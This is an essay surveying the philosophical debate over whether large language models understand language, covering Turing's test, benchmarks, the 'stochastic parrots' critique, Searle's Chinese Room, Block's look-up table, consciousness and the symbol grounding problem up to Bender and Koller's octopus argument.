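# Do language models understand language? The debate over semantic understanding and its limits

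## What the question asks, and how it came to be about language

Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether LLMs understand language, partly because the word "understand" covers several achievements, and a person can have some without the others. Suppose a nursing student reads the sentence "preeclampsia raises blood pressure". She knows that preeclampsia is a disorder of pregnancy and what blood pressure is. She can restate the sentence, translate it, and notice when another textbook contradicts it, but she may still have no idea why preeclampsia raises blood pressure. A lecturer could give her the usual explanation, which is that a placenta with a poor blood supply releases proteins that damage the lining of the mother's blood vessels and cause them to narrow. Even then, she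 might not understand the disease if she could not yet connect the high pressure with the protein in the patient's urine, the risk of seizures, or the doctors' decision to deliver the baby early.

The student has semantic understanding from the start, meaning she grasps what the words and sentences of a language mean. The lecturer gives her some explanatory understanding, so she now understands why something is the case by grasping what it depends on. Objectual understanding is understanding a subject matter, such as a disease or a branch of physics, by grasping how its parts are connected. It comes in degrees and does not always need words. A mechanic can understand an engine without having the vocabulary to describe it.

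The familiar question about LLMs concerns semantic understanding. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues write the general question as "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is whatever it is supposed to understand. Language is one possible T, and a vague one, since it could mean word meanings, English syntax or something else. S must also be specified carefully, which takes some knowledge of how these systems work.

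### How a language model works

An LLM is an artificial neural network, that is, layers of simple units joined by connections that each carry a numerical weight. Nobody writes down rules for turning an input into an output. Training sets the weights instead, through a huge number of small adjustments that each reduce a measure of error. The task in training, as Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, is to predict text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next:

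P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a well-trained network gives "be" a high probability. The error is large when the network gave the token that came next a low probability. To generate text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the sequence, runs the network on the longer sequence, and repeats.

Inside the network, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. A word starts with the same vector wherever it occurs. The transformer, the dominant design, then revises the vector layer by layer using attention, which mixes in information from other tokens according to their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention allows the network to link "it" to "class". Researchers looking for understanding inside a model study these vectors and what the network does with them.

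Developers first train a model to predict the text in a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting base model continues almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours answers people judge helpful, honest and harmless.

People often argue that an LLM merely predicts the next token and therefore cannot reason or understand. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The argument leaves out the later training, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection favours reproduction, for example, but animals do more than reproduce. The flaw in the argument does not show that LLMs understand anything, but it does mean that nobody can rule out understanding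 without studying the trained model.

Much of the debate concerned models that received only text. Many current systems also take in images or sound, search the web and run code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" broadly enough to include models that process images and tool commands. It describes an agentic LLM as a model plus a "harness", the surrounding code that builds prompts, calls tools and returns the results to the model. Commercial products usually have something similar. A claim about what "ChatGPT" understands may therefore be about a network alone or a network with a search engine attached, and one claim could be true while the other is false.

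Tool use also complicates any argument that starts from the premise that models are trained only on text. An agent that deletes a file and then fails to open it gets feedback from the world on its use of "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the sceptics' premise. They add that the feedback reaches the model mostly as text, and that they know of no test of whether acting changes the model's internal representations.

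### Form, meaning and reference

Linguists distinguish the form of language from its meaning. Form is the letters, sounds and word order that a reader sees or a listener hears, and meaning is what people convey with them. A text corpus seems to contain only form, and sceptics usually argue that predicting words has taught LLMs the form of language but not its meaning.

Syntax concerns how words combine into sentences, and semantics concerns what the words and their combinations mean. The linguist Noam Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless, whereas the same words in reverse order are not even grammatical. Chomsky thought that a statistical model might rate both strings as equally remote from English. Modern models do much better. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". Millière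 and Buckner report a large body of experiments in which models' predictions follow the structure of the sentence instead. In one such study, erasing information about grammatical number from a model's internal activity damaged its ability to make verbs agree, which is good evidence that the model had been using that information.

Sceptics can grant all this, because their doubt is about semantics. Philosophers also use "syntax" more broadly, for any handling of symbols by their shape alone. John Searle uses this broader sense in his Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book.

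The German logician Gottlob Frege divided meaning into reference and sense. He pointed out that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both stand for the planet Venus, yet a person can learn something on hearing that they are the same. The planet is the reference of both expressions, and the sense of each is the way it presents the planet. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, draws on Frege and Bertrand Russell to narrow the question about LLMs to the meaning of words and sentences.

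Frege's distinction between sense and reference is useful here because text seems to carry more information about sense than about reference. A corpus records that people mention the evening star in connection with dusk and the western sky, and a network can plausibly learn such connections, but the corpus does not contain Venus itself. Philosophers who think that words have meaning only by standing for things will want to know how a network gets from the words to the planet, while those who think a word's meaning lies mostly in its links to other words will see a much smaller gap. Frege himself would not have separated sense from reference so easily, since he thought that an expression's sense determines what it refers to.

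### How conversation became the test

The idea that language would distinguish a machine from a person is old. Descartes thought that one might build a machine that uttered words, but not one that could give a meaningful answer to whatever people said to it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) turned this idea into a test. He replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen man and woman and tries to work out which is which. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

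Turing chose typed conversation because it separates intellectual capacities from physical ones and because questions and answers can cover almost any field. Lacking human skin doesn't put a machine at a disadvantage, and the interrogator cannot ask for practical demonstrations. His sample questions cover poetry, arithmetic and chess. These reasons had little to do with language itself, which serves in this set-up as the channel through which a machine displays whatever abilities it has.

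Turing does bring in understanding in one passage, where he remarks that examiners already use a version of the game, the viva voce or oral examination, to find out whether a candidate "really understands something" or has merely "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagines a viva in which the candidate is a machine that writes sonnets. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would have done as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replies that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the machine objects that "a winter's day" means a typical one.

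That last reply shows a grasp of what a phrase means. The reply about scansion explains why the line is worded as it is, which is closer to explanatory understanding. Turing's viva tests both at once, with no way to score them separately. He didn't need to separate them, because he wanted to replace a disputed question with a test people could run.

Turing expected that in about fifty years a machine would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning. According to Millière and Buckner, LLMs now reliably pass short controlled tests of this sort. That has not ended the argument, partly because people are easy to fool. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple chatbot, Eliza, that convinced some of its users that it understood them. Researchers have since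 used the term "Eliza effect" for the tendency to credit a machine with understanding because of slight humanlike cues.

Benchmarks, standard sets of test questions with known answers, seemed more objective. Their builders worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and called the part of it concerned with interpreting text "natural language understanding". Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) used the label in naming their benchmark *GLUE*, which stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation. Their stated aim was the practical one of encouraging systems that could process language across many tasks, since earlier systems had often suited a single task or dataset.

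GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE include tasks such as textual entailment (does the second sentence follow from the first?), deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and answering yes/no questions. Google's 2022 model PaLM often matched or beat human scores on them. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) argue in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that calling such tasks "language understanding" or "reading comprehension" assumes that they require humanlike understanding. Their counterexample is a benchmark of short arguments. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote and that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The system has to choose which statement fits the argument, "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, an earlier language model, came close to human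 performance. Then a research group noticed that certain words in the statements, including "not", helped to predict the right answer. When the group altered the items to remove these cues, BERT's score fell to roughly chance.

The episode is evidence against inferring understanding from a benchmark score, but it is weaker evidence about models much larger than BERT. Mitchell and Krakauer worry that these larger models can pick up subtler cues that nobody has noticed. Because the cues would be unnoticed, the worry is hard to confirm or refute for any particular benchmark.

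### Stochastic parrots and a divided field

By 2020 the benchmarks had made "understanding" an everyday word in the field. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller objected to it, arguing that a system trained on form alone cannot learn meaning. A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whose title gave the debate its best-known phrase. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a stochastic parrot as a system that joins linguistic forms according to probabilistic patterns, without any reference to meaning.

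Taken literally, the comparison fails. LLMs memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite work showing that the models also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. The remaining charge is that a model could recombine words in new ways without meaning anything by them, and counting novel sentences does not answer that.

One AI researcher replied that systems like Google's conversational model LaMDA "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts", and accused doubters of "AI denialism". On the other side, a 2022 opinion piece predicted that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it were trained until the heat death of the universe.

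In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether respondents agreed that "some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computational resources ...". Of the respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

Mitchell and Krakauer cite this survey as evidence that the field is split into two camps, and they give the number of respondents as 480. That many people completed the survey, but the published percentages cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the main NLP venues in the preceding three years, and they exclude anyone who took no side on the statement.

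The even split also means less than it seems to. The statement is about what some possible model could do, so a researcher who thought no model in 2022 understood language could still agree with it. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the definition they thought the community should adopt. Respondents in the United States agreed more often (61%) than those in Europe (31%), and Americans were heavily overrepresented, so a different sample could have changed the total.

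Agreement rose to 67% when the imagined model also had access to images, sensor data and the like, so part of the doubt was about learning from text alone, not about machines. Only 36% of respondents thought that text-only tests could in principle measure how well a model understands language. Some researchers apparently believed that a model could acquire an understanding from text that no text-only test could measure.

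### Where the dispute stands

Four years later Millière and Buckner still describe the dispute as starkly polarised, with no agreement on how to settle it. They trace much of the trouble to the theories of what fixes meaning, or metasemantics, that people bring to the debate and often leave unstated. If words refer to things because a history of use connects them, an LLM might inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text, though critics ask whether it can do so without intending to use a word as they did. If meaning lies in the inferences that connect expressions, text looks like a good source for learning it, provided that statistical patterns among tokens amount to inferences. If meaning requires direct contact with the world, the training data of a text-only model count against it before anyone has run an experiment. So researchers with different theories of meaning can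 agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it understands.

Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that neither "stochastic parrot" nor "full understander" fits the present evidence, and that the philosophical dispute is partly about words. That seems right, but it leaves open which words to use. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the debate as being about whether machines understand natural language "and thus understand the physical and social situations that language can describe". The example of the student and her sentence about preeclampsia is a reason to doubt that understanding the language implies understanding the situation. In Mitchell and Krakauer's own account, human understanding rests on causal mental models, which let people predict, explain and intervene, and grasping word meanings is only one of the things such models make possible.

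Some recent work starts from these wider notions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) draws on mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers a neural network's internal computations, and sorts understanding into three levels by what a model connects. At the lowest level, the model links the different appearances of a single entity or property. At the second, it links facts about the world and tracks changes in them. At the highest, it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact procedure that connects them.

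## The Chinese Room and whether understanding requires consciousness

Researchers who look for understanding inside a language model assume that the right internal procedure could amount to understanding. The American philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument against that assumption in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He was responding to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Readers assume that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a representation of what people know about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story. Searle called their view strong AI, the view that a computer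 with the right program has a mind. He did not object to weak AI, which uses computers as tools for studying the mind.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of instructions in English. The instructions tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and some questions, the symbols he returns "answers", and the English instructions "the program". In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, and as good as the answers he gives to questions about English stories. Yet he understands only the English stories. He has everything that a program could give a computer, so he concludes that Schank's computer understands nothing either.

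People objected that understanding comes in degrees, and Searle agreed. He understood stories less well in French than in English, and even less well in German, but his point was that he understood no Chinese at all.

### The argument in steps

Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out as numbered axioms. In simplified form they run:

1. Programs are formal. They specify operations on symbols, and the operations depend only on the symbols' shapes.
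2. Minds have contents. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Form does not suffice for content. Having the symbols and the rules for moving them around does not guarantee knowing what they mean.
4. Therefore running a program does not suffice for having a mind.

The room is meant to support premise 3. Philosophers call the "aboutness" in premise 2 "intentionality", which has little to do with intending to do something. A belief that it is raining has intentionality because it is about the weather.

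Searle's conclusion is narrower than its reputation. He denied that a program alone could make a computer think, but he wrote that he had not tried to prove that a computer cannot think, or that only biological systems can. He considered it an open question whether people might one day build a thinking thing out of other materials. To conclude that a particular computer understands nothing, one must also assume that it has nothing relevant except its program, as Searle did for Schank's machine without much argument. He also held that brains cause minds, so anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. If he is right, no LLM understands Chinese merely because of the computation it carries out. This leaves open whether a machine running an LLM could understand Chinese, although Searle thought it scientifically out of the question that an ordinary computer's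 hardware would produce consciousness.

### Three replies

According to the systems reply, the man understands no Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the system as a whole does understand. This is an objection to the evidence for premise 3. Similarly, a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in their brain does.

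Searle answered the systems reply by having the man memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head, without the room. The whole system is now inside the man, yet he still understands no Chinese. Defenders of the reply could say that the man now has two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle thought the two were nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He added that a stomach also processes information at some level of description, so people who credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding will have trouble denying it to stomachs.

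The memorising story assumes that if any part of the man understood Chinese, the man would too. That is far from obvious, since people are unaware of much of what their brains do. The claim that the Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggle follows which also assumes what the systems reply disputes. Searle likewise complains that his opponents insist without argument that the system must understand. Both complaints seem fair. The room therefore gives premise 3 less support than Searle thought, but it gives no reason to believe the opposite.

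By 1990 Searle was treating premise 3 as a logical truth. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland answered with an analogy. Someone could shake a bar magnet in a dark room, see no light, and wrongly conclude that light cannot be electromagnetic. They suggested that people who shuffle symbols and see no meaning may be making the same mistake. Searle replied that electromagnetic waves have physical powers for science to discover, whereas 0s and 1s, considered as abstract symbols, have none. He had no objection if the Churchlands meant the physical powers of the machine running the program, but he said they would then no longer be defending the claim that the program is enough.

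The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. It doesn't dispute premise 3, but it questions whether premise 1, which is about programs, describes the whole machine. A robot has causal connections with hamburgers that a program lacks. Searle noted that this already concedes that cognition is more than symbol manipulation. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. His answer will not satisfy philosophers who think that causal connections give symbols their meaning, because on that view they do so whether or not the man inside knows about them.

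The brain-simulator reply imagines a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. If the speaker understands because of that pattern of firing, then the right form does suffice for content and premise 3 is false. Searle responded by replacing the neurons with water pipes. A man opens and closes valves according to English instructions, each connection stands for a synapse, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese, and Searle thought it absurd to say that the two together do. He said the simulation copies the formal structure of the firing but leaves out the brain's causal power to produce intentional states. He never identified that power, and he treated the question of which other materials might have it as a scientific one, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. That is reasonable,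 but it means that nobody can yet test a computer for what Searle says it lacks.

### From a rule book to learned vectors

An LLM works with learned weights and vectors instead of a hand-written rule book. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that this difference refutes the Chinese Room argument. It gives the example of a graph with lethality on one axis and speed on the other, where a rattlesnake might sit at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). An LLM learns a similar map with thousands of dimensions, on which "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree". The essay concludes that an LLM connects words to meanings, whereas the manuals in Searle's room only convert one string of symbols into another.

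This underrates the original room. The first batch of symbols was Schank's script, so Searle had already allowed the program some organised knowledge about restaurants. He also meant the argument to cover any program. Most of what an LLM does with its vectors is multiplication and addition, which a man in a room could do by hand. A fairly small model with 7 billion weights performs roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, so a man doing one per second without sleeping would take more than 400 years to produce one token. He would end up with a number that picks out a Chinese character from a list, but he still wouldn't know what the character meant. He also wouldn't know which numbers had to do with speed or lethality, because an LLM's axes aren't labelled like those on the essay's graph.

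Searle had considered neural networks by 1990. He imagined a "Chinese gym" where many men who speak only English carry out the operations of a network's nodes and connections. No one in the gym understands Chinese. One man working step by step could compute anything the men compute in parallel, so an argument that works against the rule book also works against the network.

But the change from rule books to vectors does strengthen the systems reply. A system whose internal state for "hamburger" stands in thousands of orderly relations to its states for "bun", "restaurant" and "burnt" seems to know more than which squiggle follows which. *Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) takes roughly this position. It agrees with Searle that the original room does not understand Chinese, because its rule book is too primitive to model how meanings relate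 to each other. It argues that an LLM does model these relations and so operates on meaning.

Searle argued against the idea that internal structure can supply meaning. He imagined getting bored in the room and treating the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while somebody looking through the window takes them for stock-market predictions. Because the symbols can be read in all these ways, he said, they have no meaning of their own. A critic can answer that calling the symbols chess moves does not make their pattern fit the rules of chess, and that the pattern of a long conversation in Chinese will fit very few other subjects. The strength of this answer depends on whether patterns of use can fix meaning at all.

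### Simulation and duplication

Searle also argues that people confuse simulation with duplication. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, accepts the distinction but argues that LLMs duplicate understanding rather than simulate it.

Havlík describes a machine that makes pictures on request without understanding the words. When someone asks for a "red circle on the sea", it matches each word to an item on a menu of three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds, then assembles the right one of its 27 possible pictures. A modern image generator has no such menu, and it produces a different sea and a different red each time while keeping to the meaning of the request. Havlík does not claim that this settles whether the generator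 understands, because a sceptic can always say that it only behaves as if it does, and he knows of no external criterion that would decide the matter.

Havlík therefore challenges Searle's premises. Searle had suggested that brains recognise faces without computing anything and that a computer would need an enormous amount of calculation to do the same. Neural networks running on ordinary computers now recognise faces very well, which Havlík takes as empirical evidence that abilities Searle considered specifically biological are not. This is a weak objection to the Chinese Room, because the man in the room already gives perfect answers, so Searle had granted that a program might match human performance. The networks also do an enormous amount of calculation, as Searle suggested a computer would have to.

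Havlík's better argument is that pure syntax doesn't exist. In Morse code, nobody can apply a rule about dots and dashes without telling a dot from a dash, or three dots from three dashes. He calls what makes this possible "minimal semantic content" and says that a symbol must refer to itself before it can refer to anything else. If he is right, Premise 3 rests on a separation between form and content that doesn't exist. He quotes a later passage in which Searle says that a syntactical interpretation requires a semantics. But the man in the room can tell a squiggle from a squoggle, so he has all the minimal content that Havlík asks for, and he still can't read Chinese.

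So Havlík needs to explain how a system can get from telling symbols apart to knowing what they mean. He proposes that an expression's meaning is its place in a web of relations to all the other expressions in a body of language, with no separate link to the world required. If this theory of meaning is right, an LLM that captured the web would also have captured the meaning, and its understanding would be genuine. People who think that the word "cat" has to be connected to actual cats will object that such a model only simulates understanding, however well it does so.

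Searle's analogy with a simulated rainstorm doesn't settle the matter either. Running the right procedure does not produce rain, but it does produce correct sums, and most people would call that calculating. Searle himself allowed that his desk adding machine has calculating capacities, though no intentionality. The disagreement is over whether understanding is like rain or like arithmetic in this respect. Searle compared understanding to lactation and photosynthesis, which nobody expects a program to produce, but he had no independent argument that it belongs with them.

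### Block's look-up table

One way to avoid all this would be to judge understanding by behaviour. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi come close to this when they write that if an entity can reproduce every behaviour associated with a cognitive ability, it is inappropriate to call its performance mere simulation. Searle had considered a similar argument, which he called the other-minds reply. According to this reply, we judge that other people understand Chinese by how they behave, so we should judge computers the same way. Searle answered that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out that they do.

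The philosopher Ned Block gave a clearer reason to distrust behaviour as evidence. In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. A judge types a sentence, and a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with those three lines, and so on until the hour is up. Its replies are always sensible, so it would pass an hour-long version of Turing's test. But it only looks things up, and the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it, and his example works just as well for understanding.

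No one could build Block's machine. If the judge had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 30 turns, the list would need 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument doesn't depend on building it, because the claim that understanding simply is the right behaviour covers every possible machine. But the size of the list matters a good deal for evidence about actual machines. No real system can hold a long open conversation by looking it up, so a system that succeeds must be using a more compact method. This applies to LLMs, whose weights are far too few to list the possible conversations.

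A more economical process need not be understanding, since BERT's reliance on cues such as the word "not" was economical too. To find out what a model is doing, researchers have to examine its internal workings. Block's argument gives them a reason to look, because it leaves room for some programs to work in the right way while others do not. According to Searle, no program is enough, whatever the researchers find. A person can accept the look-up table as a counterexample and still reject the Chinese Room, as many people who study the insides of models in effect do.

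### Does understanding have to be conscious?

Searle's numbered premises don't mention consciousness, but much of the thought experiment's persuasiveness depends on it. We imagine the man's experience, in which the English stories make sense and the Chinese ones are squiggles, and we conclude that nothing in the room understands Chinese. If understanding could occur without anyone experiencing it, the man's experience would be much weaker evidence for that conclusion.

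It is unclear how far Searle meant to rely on consciousness in 1980. His paper that year remarks that other kinds of chemistry might produce "consciousness, intentionality, and all the rest of it", so Nonzero's essay is not quite right to claim that the paper never mentions consciousness. But Searle's argument does not use the remark, and he defines intentionality only as the feature by which certain mental states are directed at objects and states of affairs. He opened a 1990 article by asking whether a machine could have conscious thoughts. By 2010, in a sentence the essay quotes, he was describing the room as a demonstration that running a program is not sufficient "for consciousness or intentionality".

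What connects the two is Searle's view, set out in other writings, that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could become conscious. Added to the original argument, this gives a second and separate case against machine understanding:

1. Understanding a sentence requires states that are about something.
2. A state is about something only if it is conscious or could become conscious.
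3. Therefore a system that could never be conscious understands no sentences.

Applying this argument to LLMs also requires knowing that they could never be conscious, which nobody has shown. Most of the dispute, however, is about premise 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, someone who rejects Searle's link between understanding and consciousness can hold both that running a program creates understanding without consciousness and that a robot might be conscious but understand no language.

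According to Havlík, the philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard argues that consciousness cannot be a condition of understanding language, because people sometimes understand it unconsciously. Such cases count against the idea that understanding must be conscious at the time. They are less of a problem for Searle, who required only that the state could become conscious, because these people are conscious beings who might later become aware of what they had taken in. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) accuse Søgaard of neglecting the difference between language as people use it and the inert strings of symbols on a hard drive or in a library book. Their criticism does not depend on any view about consciousness.

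Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi make the fullest case for separating understanding from consciousness. They distinguish structural meaning, the pattern of relations among concepts that supports coherent inference, from phenomenal access to meaning, the experience of grasping it. In their view, LLMs grasp structural meaning but may have no experience. They argue that Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose mistook understanding without experience for a lack of understanding.

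One of their examples is the mathematical idea of a group, which is a set with an operation that obeys a few simple rules. When mathematicians such as Évariste Galois introduced the idea, it had many consequences that nobody had thought of, and later mathematicians found them. The example makes a good case that meaning can include more than anyone is conscious of. It gives less support to the claim about understanding, because a textbook contains plenty of group theory and no one thinks that the textbook understands it. That claim depends on their further claim that an LLM, unlike a book, is sensitive to meaning and responds to it, for instance when it translates a poem it has never encountered before. This is a real difference, but a follower of Searle will say that the man in the room responds to the symbols too.

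Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi also discuss the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, they say, she gains a new way of accessing information she already had, but no extra layer of meaning. In a footnote, however, they allow that her first experience of colour comes already sorted into perceptual categories and so gives her "a certain meaningful content". If so, experience does add something to the meaning of words like "red". Their case is stronger for words like "group" or "Tuesday", where it is hard to say what experience would add.

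### Consciousness without meaning

Krzanowski (2025) argues in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* that consciousness would not be enough for an LLM to understand language. He imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, and an Egyptologist can read the result, but the copier understands none of it. Proving that an LLM was conscious would therefore not show that it understood its own sentences.

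This seems correct, and it should be compatible with Searle's argument, since the man in his room is conscious too. But it counts against the expectation that a discovery about machine consciousness will settle the argument about understanding. According to Krzanowski, the copier has no states that can be correct or incorrect for the copier himself. Understanding a sentence means being committed to how things are, being sensitive to error and responding to reasons.

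Krzanowski then argues that LLMs lack these commitments because they optimise the probability of text and not its truth. This part of his argument is weaker. He says he is describing the training objective, not denying that the models contain structured representations, yet he concludes that an LLM has no representation of meaning. That looks like Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy, since it infers what a model does from how it was trained. Researchers can investigate whether a model keeps track of truth or corrects itself when given a reason.

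### Chalmers's two kinds of understanding, and "mu"

In *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, slides for a March 2023 debate at New York University, the Australian philosopher David Chalmers (2023) suggested clarifying the word "understand" and proposed two new terms. To b-understand is to behave as if one understands, and to e-understand is to have the experience of understanding. He thought that the language models of the time might b-understand but not e-understand. He said that the question of whether they really understood, beyond that, at some point becomes one about words. His final answer to "do current LLMs understand?" was "mu", a Zen Buddhist term used to reject a question rather than answer yes or no.

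In these slides, the "e" in "e-understanding" stands for experience. Chalmers reportedly used it in a later talk to mean explanatory understanding, which is different, since a person can feel that they understand why something happens and be completely wrong about it. A claim that LLMs lack "e-understanding" could therefore use the term in either sense.

Chalmers's terms help clarify the disagreement. Someone who believes that understanding must be conscious is asking about e-understanding, and a conversation with a chatbot is unlikely to satisfy them. Someone who relies on Turing's test is asking about b-understanding, which Block's look-up table has in full. Neither term covers the process that produces the behaviour, which was the point of Block's example. The look-up table and a machine that works out its answers from a compact model of the subject might behave alike for an hour, and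 neither need experience anything. Perhaps it is a matter of words whether only the second machine understands, but the look-up table could not continue the conversation past the hour its entries cover.

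## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

If an LLM trained only on text answers from a compact model of a subject, it must have learned that model from the text. Many sceptics think that text lacks something that understanding requires. Unlike Searle, who held that no program could be enough for understanding, they object to training on text alone, and another kind of training might supply what is missing.

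### A Chinese dictionary written in Chinese

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the objection its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself instead of depending on the people who interpret them. His example is a person who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the person never learns what any of them mean.

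Harnad considered learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary difficult but not hopeless for someone who already speaks another language. Codebreakers do something similar with ancient scripts, relying on their first language, their knowledge of the world and their guesses about what the writers would have discussed. He thought nobody could learn Chinese this way as a first language. In a footnote, he added that this would be just as impossible with the whole of Chinese literature instead of the dictionary, which is close to how developers now train LLMs.

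Stevan Harnad thought that only some words need their own link to the world. If a person has learned from experience to recognise horses and stripes, then defining a zebra as a horse with stripes grounds the new word too, and the person could recognise a zebra without ever having seen one. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a person must ground directly before definitions can supply the rest. Text can therefore teach many meanings to a learner who has already grounded some words in experience, but the dispute about LLMs is over whether it can do so for a learner that has grounded none.

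*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's target was narrower than Searle's. Harnad criticized only symbolic AI, meaning programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, and he listed freedom from the grounding problem among the strengths of neural networks. This doesn't help a text-only LLM much, because the networks he had in mind would learn from sensory input, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. An LLM receives tokens, which are as arbitrary as Chinese characters are to someone who can't read them. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still retells the dictionary story and presents text as ungrounded.

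### The octopus

Thirty years after Harnad, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned the worry into an argument about training data. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) They define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, meaning what speakers want to convey or get done. M is the set of pairs (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding e means recovering i from it. The intent behind "Open the window!" is about a window, something outside language. Intents can also be about bank accounts, computer files or imaginary worlds.

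In their best-known thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

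Small talk goes well, since a reply only has to fit what came before. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked for B. O has seen the words "coconut" and "rope" but never the objects, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say to similarly worded messages. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O has no idea what she means and cannot help her.

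Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only expressions, that is, only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a system to learn the relation.
4. Therefore a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller say the amount of text makes no difference, because O can listen for as long as it likes. They also typed A's plea about the bear into GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so a text-trained system's failure in the emergency is no longer evidence for the argument. Their success doesn't refute it, because they were trained on a great deal of text about bears, while O has read only two people's messages.

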